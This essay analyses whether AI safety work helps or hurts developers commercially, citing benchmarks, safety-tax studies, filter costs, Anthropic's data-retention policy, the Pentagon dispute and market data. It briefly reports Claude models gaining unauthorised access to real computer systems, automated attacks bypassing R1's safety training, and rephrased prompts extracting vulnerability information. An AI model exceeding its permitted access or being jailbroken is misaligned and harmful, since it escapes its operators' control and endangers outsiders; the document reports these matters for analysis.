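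Later tests give little sign that safety improves with general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy separately from honesty, meaning whether a model under pressure states what it believes. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 each completed about 53% of ordinary tasks, but when they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88% of the time and MobileAgent 31%.

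Wang and colleagues found more mixed results. Among about 20 models, capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at retail tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they extended the test to 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. We would expect both changes if safety methods were becoming commoditized, but both are within the margin of error.

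Among newer models, the link between capability and avoiding harm still looks weak. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of 15 models by a clear margin but was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, a much less capable Chinese model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worse at avoiding harm.

More capable models seem to be more accurate and to know more about morality, whoever builds them, but not to be much better at resisting attacks or temptation. Rivals will have to spend something to get that resistance, though it may still be cheap.

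### Renting a safety researcher

AI agents can now do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection. Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a small model and posted the result for the others to build on. The small models came from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and Google, among others, so the approach isn't tied to Anthropic's models. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

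An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The 28 researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

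Another of their experiments is closer to a frontier developer's work. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised that model's score on an alignment audit to 65% in about 60 hours, with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The real gap may well be wider, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit and the audit covers only the ten failures. Still, Chen and colleagues have published their code for the main experiments, and a developer with far less experience than Anthropic could run something similar.

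These agents need a benchmark to check whether a fix has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such benchmark. Researchers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to rely on indirect tests, decide how much each one proves and work out whether several tests share the same flaw. People often get these judgments wrong, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

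People also still seem to matter in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that when agents created benchmarks, humans played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human's idea didn't help their agents, but people had already chosen the benchmarks in that study. Agents may also do this work badly. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

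These limits weaken the case for commoditization less than they might seem to, because the failures customers care most about, such as hijacked agents and invented facts, are among the easiest to measure. Agents can therefore already supply the safety skills most likely to earn a premium.

### Knowing a method and making it work

People who expect a lasting advantage can reply that the skill to apply safety methods doesn't spread with the methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes an Anthropic project in which nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieves with correct labels. Two of the researchers had closed 23% of it in seven days, and the agents closed 97% in five, for about $18,000. The code is public, so any rival can use it, but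 even the team that ran the project got no clear gain when it tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei similarly says that training a model to give shorter answers can make it leave out parts of the code it was asked to write. He compares this to whack-a-mole and says that Anthropic runs hundreds of tests to catch such side effects. A rival that copies the training method without the tests may not notice these side effects.

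Wang and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking test and more than half in the jailbreak test. But the study included only a few models from each company, and the differences could reflect priorities as easily as skill, since a developer that doesn't care about jailbreaks will do badly on that test even if it knows how to stop them.

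Testing whether skill matters would require watching a rival adopt a published method and make a serious effort with it. Suppose developer A's agents fall for 1% of new attacks and developer B's for 6%. A publishes its defence, and B builds it into its next model and spends as much on it as A did. If B's rate then drops to about 1%, the method explains the difference. If B is still at 4% two or three models later, with similar capability and everything A has published, A probably has a skill that B can't learn from its papers. The attacks must be new to both developers each time, because B could reach 1% on old ones by training on them.

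## The case that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage

If safety methods become standard and cheap, a careful developer will be level with its rivals. A more pessimistic view is that it will fall behind them, because much of its safety spending protects people who will never pay it anything.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of others without their consent. Economists call the harm to the victims an externality. The report cites economic studies of pollution and tobacco, two older cases of the same problem.

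Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and prevents $400 million of expected harm, of which $10 million would have fallen on customers. Society gains a net $350 million. But even if customers pay the full $10 million the safeguard is worth to them, the developer loses $40 million a year. A rival without the safeguard can spend that money on training or lower prices.

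The developer would break even if courts made it pay for about a tenth of the harm to outsiders. Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would do so. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the model's developer shares responsibility with the companies that build and run the application and with the user. Lawmakers could settle the question, but a country may hesitate to slow its own developers if it thinks other countries aren't taking similar measures.

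The argument is convincing for third-party safety, but it is less clear how much this kind of safety work holds a developer back in practice. Several of the works that Bengio and colleagues cite on this point are formal models of idealised races, which can show that a careful firm might lose but are not evidence that this has happened. The size of the disadvantage depends on the size of the safety tax, parts of which researchers have measured.

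### Capability lost in training

The oldest worry is that safety training makes a model less able, a loss called the "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on this to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It is the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score didn't fall.

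*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this drop in s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by giving reasoning training to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huang and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using two datasets. The responses in one dataset contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. Huang and colleagues then tested the model on mathematics and science problems and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

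| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model almost harmless, but lowered its reasoning score by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by only seven points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

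The tax also varied between models. SafeChain lowered the science test score of a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 by only one point, perhaps because SafeChain's examples also came from a DeepSeek model. But the R1-trained model's harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

These figures probably overstate how much reasoning ability a frontier developer's model would lose. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and included no reasoning problems to preserve that ability. DeepSeek's report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a late stage of training meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The SafeChain paper had found that SafeChain improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues contradict that result.

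Researchers have since proposed safety training methods that do less harm to a model's capabilities. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and adjusts the rest. *SAVeR²* describes another, which first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards responses that pass automatic checks. These methods reduce the disadvantage, but they are public, so they don't give any developer a lead.

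### The price of a filter

Misuse filters use computing power and refuse some customers' requests, but they don't make the main model less capable, because they leave it unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about 19 conversations.

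A year later, both drawbacks were much smaller. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new version of the filters on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05%. At that rate, it would stop about 500 conversations in a million, compared with about 3,800 for the earlier filters. Some of those 500 would be real attempts at misuse, so fewer than 500 would be wrongful refusals.

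The researchers started with a single filter that reads each answer together with the question, which needed about 50% more computing power than the previous system. They then added a smaller filter in front of it that passed on only the suspicious tenth of the traffic. Together with other engineering improvements, this cut the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced, brought the total reduction to a factor of more than 40. In 1,700 hours of attacks on the finished system, no tester found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

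If the previous filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new ones add roughly 0.9% (24 × 1.5 / 40). The comparison is rough because the filters were used on different models. At these rates, a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models would have paid about $2.4 billion a year for the old filters and would pay around $90 million for the new ones.

An average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a few customers. Most people never ask about pathogens, but a vaccine laboratory mostly asks about them and may prefer a developer with a looser filter. The measurements also come from only one developer. For a rival that hasn't done the same engineering, filters may still be about as burdensome as they were in 2025, in which case safety competence partly consists of making filters less burdensome. That would be valuable if a law required every developer to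 run such filters, but it gives no advantage over a rival that runs none.

### Weeks of delay

Safety work can also delay training, and a developer can't recover lost time as easily as it can cut the cost of a filter. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors' and affect its revenue growth.

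In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned more generally that its duties as a public benefit corporation may conflict with its financial performance. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The admission is notable because Anthropic's chief executive argues that safety and commercial success go together.

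The prospectus is weak evidence that safety actually handicaps a developer, though. Companies list many things that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over risks that a company failed to disclose. The month's delay did happen, but any developer has a commercial reason to stop thieves from running its model without paying, so only part of the delay was for protecting outsiders.

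Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and thinks growth disappointed partly because its models had slipped relative to rivals' in practical quality. If a month's delay cost a developer of that size 5% of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be about $840 million. The 5% is a guess, but even 1%, or $168 million, would exceed the yearly cost of the new filters in the example above.

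A delay could also carry over to later models. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is for its models to improve their successors, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. If a developer relies on its models to do research and finishes one a month late, it also starts the next round of research a month late and has to use the old model in the meantime.

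Shareholders may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, market analysts could judge Anthropic "slow and too safe". Google, Microsoft and Meta also answer to shareholders, but they can offset a weak quarter in AI with income from other businesses.

A delay puts a developer behind only if its rivals don't delay as well. If OpenAI and Google also spent a month securing their weights, all three would release later and none would fall behind the others. Anthropic therefore lost at most a month relative to its rivals, and the actual loss depends on how long they spent on the same work.

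### The newcomer's advantage

Safety may also hold back well-known developers more than obscure ones. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, model a market with one established company and one newcomer. The established company damages its reputation if its model falls below a safety standard, while the newcomer faces a looser standard or none. They say the standards differ because regulators tend to aim rules at models trained with the most computing power, and because the public is more likely to discover faults in a model that many people use.

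In their model, each company trains a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. This is far simpler than a language model, but its errors shrink in a similar way as the training data grows. Every input has a best-performing answer and a safest answer, and the two differ. A company labels a share α of its data with the best-performing answers and the rest with the safest ones. With unlimited data, the result is

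performance loss = (1 − α)² × L

safety violation = α² × L

where *L* measures how far the two kinds of answer disagree. If the safety violation may not exceed τ, the established company can't raise α above √(τ/L). However much data it collects, it is left with a performance loss of (√L − √τ)².

A newcomer with no safety standard to meet sets α to 1. Its loss then shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/N^ν, where *N* is the amount of data it has and ν measures how quickly data helps. It catches up with the established company when

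N ≈ (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

apart from a constant factor. This number is finite, so the newcomer can overtake a company that has infinite data.

Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from research on language models. If a stricter standard forces the established company to use the safest answers for 20% of its data instead of 10%, its performance loss quadruples, and the newcomer needs only about 1/59 as much data as before to catch up.

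The newcomer's advantage is smaller in less extreme cases. If the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. As the established company's data grows, the amount the newcomer needs grows more slowly and eventually levels off. A newcomer that must meet a looser safety standard than the established company can still catch up. But each time the gap between the two companies' best achievable performance halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times more data at first, and about 15 times more in later halvings. If both had to meet the same standard, the advantage would disappear.

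Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that all users choose the model that performs best overall, so nobody pays extra for safety. People who expect safety to be a lasting advantage would reject that assumption. The result also requires safety and performance to conflict. If a single model could do best on both, an established company with unlimited data would keep all its users. The analysis covers only the newcomer's entry into the market. A newcomer that succeeds will attract users and regulators, and may soon face the stricter standard too.

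DeepSeek looked much like this newcomer in early 2025. Huang and colleagues note that its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks, while one team of testers reported that their automated attacks got past R1's safety training every time. DeepSeek also had an effective method of training models to reason, so these results don't show that it caught up because it neglected safety.

Anthropic fits the model less well, because it chose a strict standard while it was still a newcomer. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe a penalty for being prominent, which OpenAI, Google and Meta would face too. They warn that newcomers who exploit their looser standards could start a "race to the bottom for safety".

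### What carelessness costs

Some safety work, such as defending agents against hijacking, recovers its cost by making the product better. A model that follows instructions is also easier to sell than one that only continues a text. The definition in *SAVeR²* leaves out these benefits, because it counts an improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero and excludes what customers would pay for better behaviour. A disadvantage is most plausible for work that mainly benefits outsiders, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon and delaying its release until the tests are done.

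Even where safety work puts a developer at a disadvantage, skipping it is risky. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the investment research firm Morningstar says a failure can bring legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. It expects failures to do more damage as models write code and operate computers. A careless developer may therefore lose more time after an accident than it saved.

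Suppose a month of extra testing costs $840 million, as in the estimate above, and a serious accident would cost the developer $10 billion. The testing is worth its price if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 8.4 percentage points. A developer that thinks accidents are rare, or that courts will hold someone else liable, will skip the testing.

This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion would bear at most a tenth of it, even if the courts held it fully responsible.

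## Whether customers pay for safety

Safety work puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if customers pay for it. Buyers' statements are the weakest evidence that they do, because a buyer can tell an interviewer that safety matters without spending any money on it. Purchases are better evidence, but a company that buys Claude gets its coding skill and its safety together, so the purchase alone doesn't show which of them the company wanted. The most informative cases are those in which customers reacted to a single safety decision by a developer. Such cases are rare, and the best documented ones concern Anthropic.

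### What buyers say

The survey result most favourable to safety comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic. In 2024 it asked companies why they had switched models. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price at 44% and performance at 42%, but the gaps are too small for the order to mean much. The survey also treated security and safety as one answer, so it grouped companies worried about leaking customer records with companies worried about helping a terrorist.

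Capability matters more in a later survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies, which Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) published in January as *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, so any bias probably runs opposite to Menlo's. Companies were using Anthropic's models mainly for software development and data analysis, and their executives consistently cited rapid gains in capability as the reason. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers had one of its most advanced models in production, while many of OpenAI's customers still used older models that worked well enough.

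The executives did mention trust, though not always trust in a model's behaviour. When an established software supplier offered an AI product, 65% preferred to buy it from that supplier, because they trusted it and because integration and purchasing were simpler. This kind of trust mostly benefits Microsoft, whose Copilot products led in office chat and coding. Over a third of the companies preferred closed models, which only the developer can release or license, to open ones such as DeepSeek's, partly for data security. Wang, Kahl and Xu find this surprising, presumably because a company can run an open model on its own computers without sending its data to anyone.

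*Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage* (Pink), a brand study by the polling company Morning Consult, measured which needs buyers associate with eight AI suppliers. A positive score means that buyers link a brand with a need more often than the brand's general prominence would predict. Among business managers, Anthropic scored +6 for governance that would satisfy an auditor. For reliability, it scored +3, compared with −1 for OpenAI and −5 for Google. But on "Trustworthy AI", which Pink calls the most important need in the category, Anthropic scored only −1 among business managers and +1 among IT managers. Its worst score, −7, was for delivering results a company can measure.

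Anthropic thus has a reputation for being well governed, but it doesn't seem to stand out for trust in general. Pink reports no sample size, so a difference of one or two points may be noise. The scores also don't measure whether a good reputation for governance leads to sales. Only about a quarter of the respondents had used Anthropic's products in the previous four weeks, the lowest share among the eight brands.

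Buyers can also worry about safety without wanting to pay a developer for it. In August 2026 the news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Among companies that test AI products before release, 61% had seen at least one product pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. Among companies that deploy agents, 42% expected to keep human approval of changes to live systems for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

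VentureBeat asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year. Human review came first with 30%, and safety and policy evaluation got 11%, down from 16% in July. Respondents volunteered, and different people answered each month, so the changes may not hold for companies in general. Still, the answers suggest that many companies are turning to human checks as a substitute for a safer model.

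None of these percentages is a price. A choice experiment could provide one. Researchers would show each buyer pairs of imaginary agents that differ in cost and safety, ask which the buyer would choose, and fit a formula such as

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = s × (A's safety lead) − p × (A's extra cost)

*s* and *p* measure how strongly safety and cost affect the choice. A buyer is indifferent when *d* is zero, so each unit of safety is worth *s*/*p*. Suppose the answers imply that lowering the attack success rate by one percentage point adds 0.4 to *d*, and each extra $10,000 a year subtracts 0.5. A percentage point is then worth 0.4/0.5 × $10,000, or $8,000 a year. If A's attack success rate were two points lower and it cost $10,000 more a year, about 57% of buyers would choose it. The choices are hypothetical, but buyers can't choose more safety without accepting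 a higher price.

### What buyers do

Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company, tracks how many of its American business customers pay each AI developer. Its index covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026) and counts a business as a user if it made any payment that month. The figures below come from TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) and Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

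| Share of Ramp's customers paying | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| xAI | – | 4% | 6.3% |

Google had 6.2% in July, but some companies get its AI as part of Google Workspace, which may not appear as a separate payment.

Coding skill seems to explain Anthropic's lead among Ramp's customers better than safety does. Those customers tend to be smaller companies and often work in technology. If fear of failures were driving sales, Anthropic should do best among large companies, which have the most to lose, but in January it was well behind OpenAI there. Wang, Kahl and Xu found that 78% of the large companies in their sample used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's. They also cite a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, where the figures were about 85% for OpenAI and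 55% for Anthropic. The comparison isn't clean, because Anthropic was gaining quickly and large companies had often started with OpenAI before Claude was a serious alternative.

Spending data support the same conclusion. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. About 80% of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic came from 1% of businesses, largely start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Programmers care whether an agent deletes their files, but they can test its code before anyone relies on it. They therefore depend less on the developer's safety work than, for example, a hospital that gives an agent access to patients' records.

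Companies may be more likely to pay extra for safety in customer service, where their own customers see an AI agent's mistakes. Customer service's share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Yet Ramp expects these departments to choose cheaper, faster models over the most capable ones. Ramp credits the rapid growth of xAI, now part of SpaceX, to a good coding product and a popular agent, and doesn't cite safety as a reason.

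According to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*, Anthropic earned the most revenue of any developer in July 2026, even though its tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill, were the most expensive. A higher price per token doesn't always make a task more expensive, because a better model may use fewer tokens. Customers who pay more for Claude could also be paying for the quality of its code rather than for safety.

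Comparing Anthropic's own models helps a little, because they all share the company's reputation. Fable 5, launched in June, was the most capable model it sold to the general public. In Ramp's breakdown of spending for July, the cheaper Opus 4.8 had 28% and Fable 5 had 8% (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). IT之家 reported that businesses also spent only about three quarters as much on Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper model from OpenAI. So Anthropic's reputation didn't stop customers from choosing a lower price.

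Anthropic's third quarter offers another test. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $17 billion, after rising 144% the quarter before. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz blames the slip in model quality, Fable's rules on storing customers' data, and perhaps the season. Meanwhile, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% within two months of launching GPT-5.6, according to *Financial Times* figures that Willison quotes.

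The slowdown in Anthropic's growth is moderate evidence that capability drives sales, because a few months of weaker models should have mattered less if customers had chosen Anthropic mainly for safety. The evidence isn't stronger because growth of 144% in a quarter could hardly have continued anyway, and because Anthropic's safety record also changed over the summer. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

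Anthropic's sales also produced little profit. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The main cause was expensive short-term computing, and the company also booked $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

### The Pentagon dispute

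In February 2026 Anthropic lost a customer because of a safety policy. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

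In the court case that followed, Nolan reports, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

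The cause is clear in this case, unlike in the sales figures. The Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic because Anthropic kept a restriction that mainly protected people who were not party to the sale. The restriction made the model less valuable to the Pentagon, which wanted one without it.

Most customers aren't governments, though, and a company that doesn't want to build weapons loses nothing under these restrictions. It might even see the refusal as evidence that Anthropic keeps its word when doing so is expensive. Anthropic's growth is at least consistent with that. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, and by May more of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. But better coding models would have produced the same figures, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute.

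The government also did more than an ordinary dissatisfied customer could. A bank that dislikes a developer's terms can buy elsewhere, but it can't tell every other bank to do the same or issue an official warning about the developer. A safety restriction would therefore do a developer less commercial harm in a normal negotiation than it did in this dispute.

### Thirty days of stored prompts

The disagreement over customers' data involved ordinary companies and is a better guide to the commercial market. Many businesses had zero data retention, under which Anthropic didn't keep their prompts or Claude's answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 and similar models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required it to keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. It could keep material for up to two years if its filters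 flagged the material as a violation.

The policy was meant to catch misuse that no single conversation reveals. A hacker can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless on its own. A filter that checks one exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Stored data lets a developer compare accounts over time, which can also expose someone using an employee's stolen password. The policy therefore protected the public and, to some extent, the customers themselves.

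Customers saw a new risk to their confidential data. Within two days, Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to a Verge report summarised in Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Forrester, a technology advisory firm, called the change "a huge adjustment" in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Banks and law firms have their own duties of confidentiality, and some must tell every client when another company starts to hold that client's data.

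The best evidence that the terms deterred buyers comes from Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate such a problem. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic acknowledged that many companies, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had made a similar point in August, saying that Fable had disappointed because of its price and its data-storage requirements (quoted in Сизов, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, 2026). Kharazian attributed the requirements to regulators, whereas Anthropic describes them as its own policy.

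It is much harder to estimate how many sales Anthropic lost because of the terms, since Fable was also expensive, changed price several times in July, and was off the market for part of June. On 1 September, Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention until a new system was ready. If data retention had been the main obstacle, sales should then have recovered. But in October, businesses' spending on Anthropic's tokens rose only 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI, according to Ramp. This suggests that the terms didn't have a large effect, though banks big enough to have negotiated over them probably don't manage their spending through Ramp.

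The new system keeps most of the monitoring without Anthropic holding the data. A customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. More than 100 companies helped with the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by 23 November customers could keep the records on their own servers.

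Anthropic took twelve weeks to offer eligible customers an exemption and about five and a half months to deliver the replacement. A developer with less safety competence might have had to choose between dropping the monitoring and losing the banks. One customer says in a testimonial that the safeguards let it use AI in regulated parts of its business that had been off limits. Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, but the claim is plausible.

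Yet Anthropic doesn't charge for the system or change the model's price for customers who use it. The system is a condition of the sale to these customers, much like the security department's limit in the earlier invoice example. In August, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was already trying to outdo Anthropic with new privacy protections.

### Losses that safety might prevent

Safety work can also prevent losses, even if no customer pays extra for it. For example, in Fable's first weeks on sale, researchers at Amazon found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of the model just by rephrasing a question, according to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026). Amazon took this to the White House, and the government imposed an export control. Anthropic had to withdraw the model and could not sell it again until 1 July, apparently after an interruption of at least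 two weeks.

Amazon owns part of Anthropic but also sells rival models, and some analysts suspected it of acting as a competitor. Whatever Amazon's motive, Anthropic lost sales of its best model just after launch because of a weakness in a safeguard against harm to outsiders. The government imposed this penalty. Customers hadn't stopped buying because of the weakness and may not have known about it.

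Customers seem to have reacted little to other incidents. Anthropic disclosed the three cases of unauthorised access on 30 July, and the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic went from 43.5% in July to 43.7% in September. By early August people were also discussing OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, yet OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly. These measures are crude, because Ramp's index still counts a company that has halved its spending, and new models may have brought in as many customers as the incidents drove away.

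Lawsuits could also cost developers money. OpenAI faces suits from American states and private plaintiffs. Until courts decide such cases or the parties settle, a developer can only guess how much it saves by being careful.

Insurance could make developers pay each year for the harm they are expected to cause. An insurer that expects a developer to cause $40 million of covered harm a year has to charge at least that much. If better safeguards halve the expected harm, competition between insurers should lower the premium by about $20 million. This works only if insurers can judge well enough which developers are safer.

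Insurance gives developers little incentive to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because a policy pays only up to a limit. Suppose a developer has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its policy covers $1 billion. The insurer's expected payment is $1 million a year, while the expected harm is $1 billion. Halving the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only about $500,000 in premiums. Anthropic similarly told investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Nolan, that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

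### Whose safety customers pay for

The evidence suggests that customers pay, to a limited extent, for safety that protects them. Companies in regulated industries want to keep control of their data, and a developer that can't offer this loses some of their business. Many companies also worry about agents that fail in front of their customers. But companies seem to treat safety mostly as a requirement and then choose on capability and price, so a safer developer gains sales only until its rivals meet the requirement too. None of the sales figures shows that customers pay more for a model that is safer than they require.

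The evidence suggests that protecting third parties is a commercial disadvantage. The Pentagon stopped buying because of restrictions that protected other people, and banks and law firms objected to monitoring meant largely to catch criminals. When weak protection for outsiders did hurt sales, it was because a government stepped in. But the US government has penalised Anthropic both for restricting its models too much and for protecting one of them too little, so a developer can't count on governments to reward caution either.

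Anthropic has also estimated some of the revenue that stricter rules could put at risk. Rowan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, reports that customers Anthropic believed had broken its usage policies or commercial terms brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Some of them may have broken terms unrelated to safety, and Anthropic doesn't predict that it will lose all of their business. But it warned investors that stricter enforcement may reduce its revenue and growth, and a developer that checked its customers less closely could keep that revenue.

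## Whether customers can tell which developer is safer

Customers will pay more for a safer model only if they can tell which model is safer. A developer knows how thoroughly it tested a model and what the tests found, while a buyer mostly sees published scores and sales material. Economists have studied markets where sellers know more than buyers since the 1970s, and much of what they found is discouraging for careful sellers.

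### One price for both

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took used cars as an example. Owners know their cars' faults and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers offer even less.

In Akerlof's formal version, quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so both could gain from a sale. But at a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which a buyer values at only 0.75*p*, so no one buys at any price.

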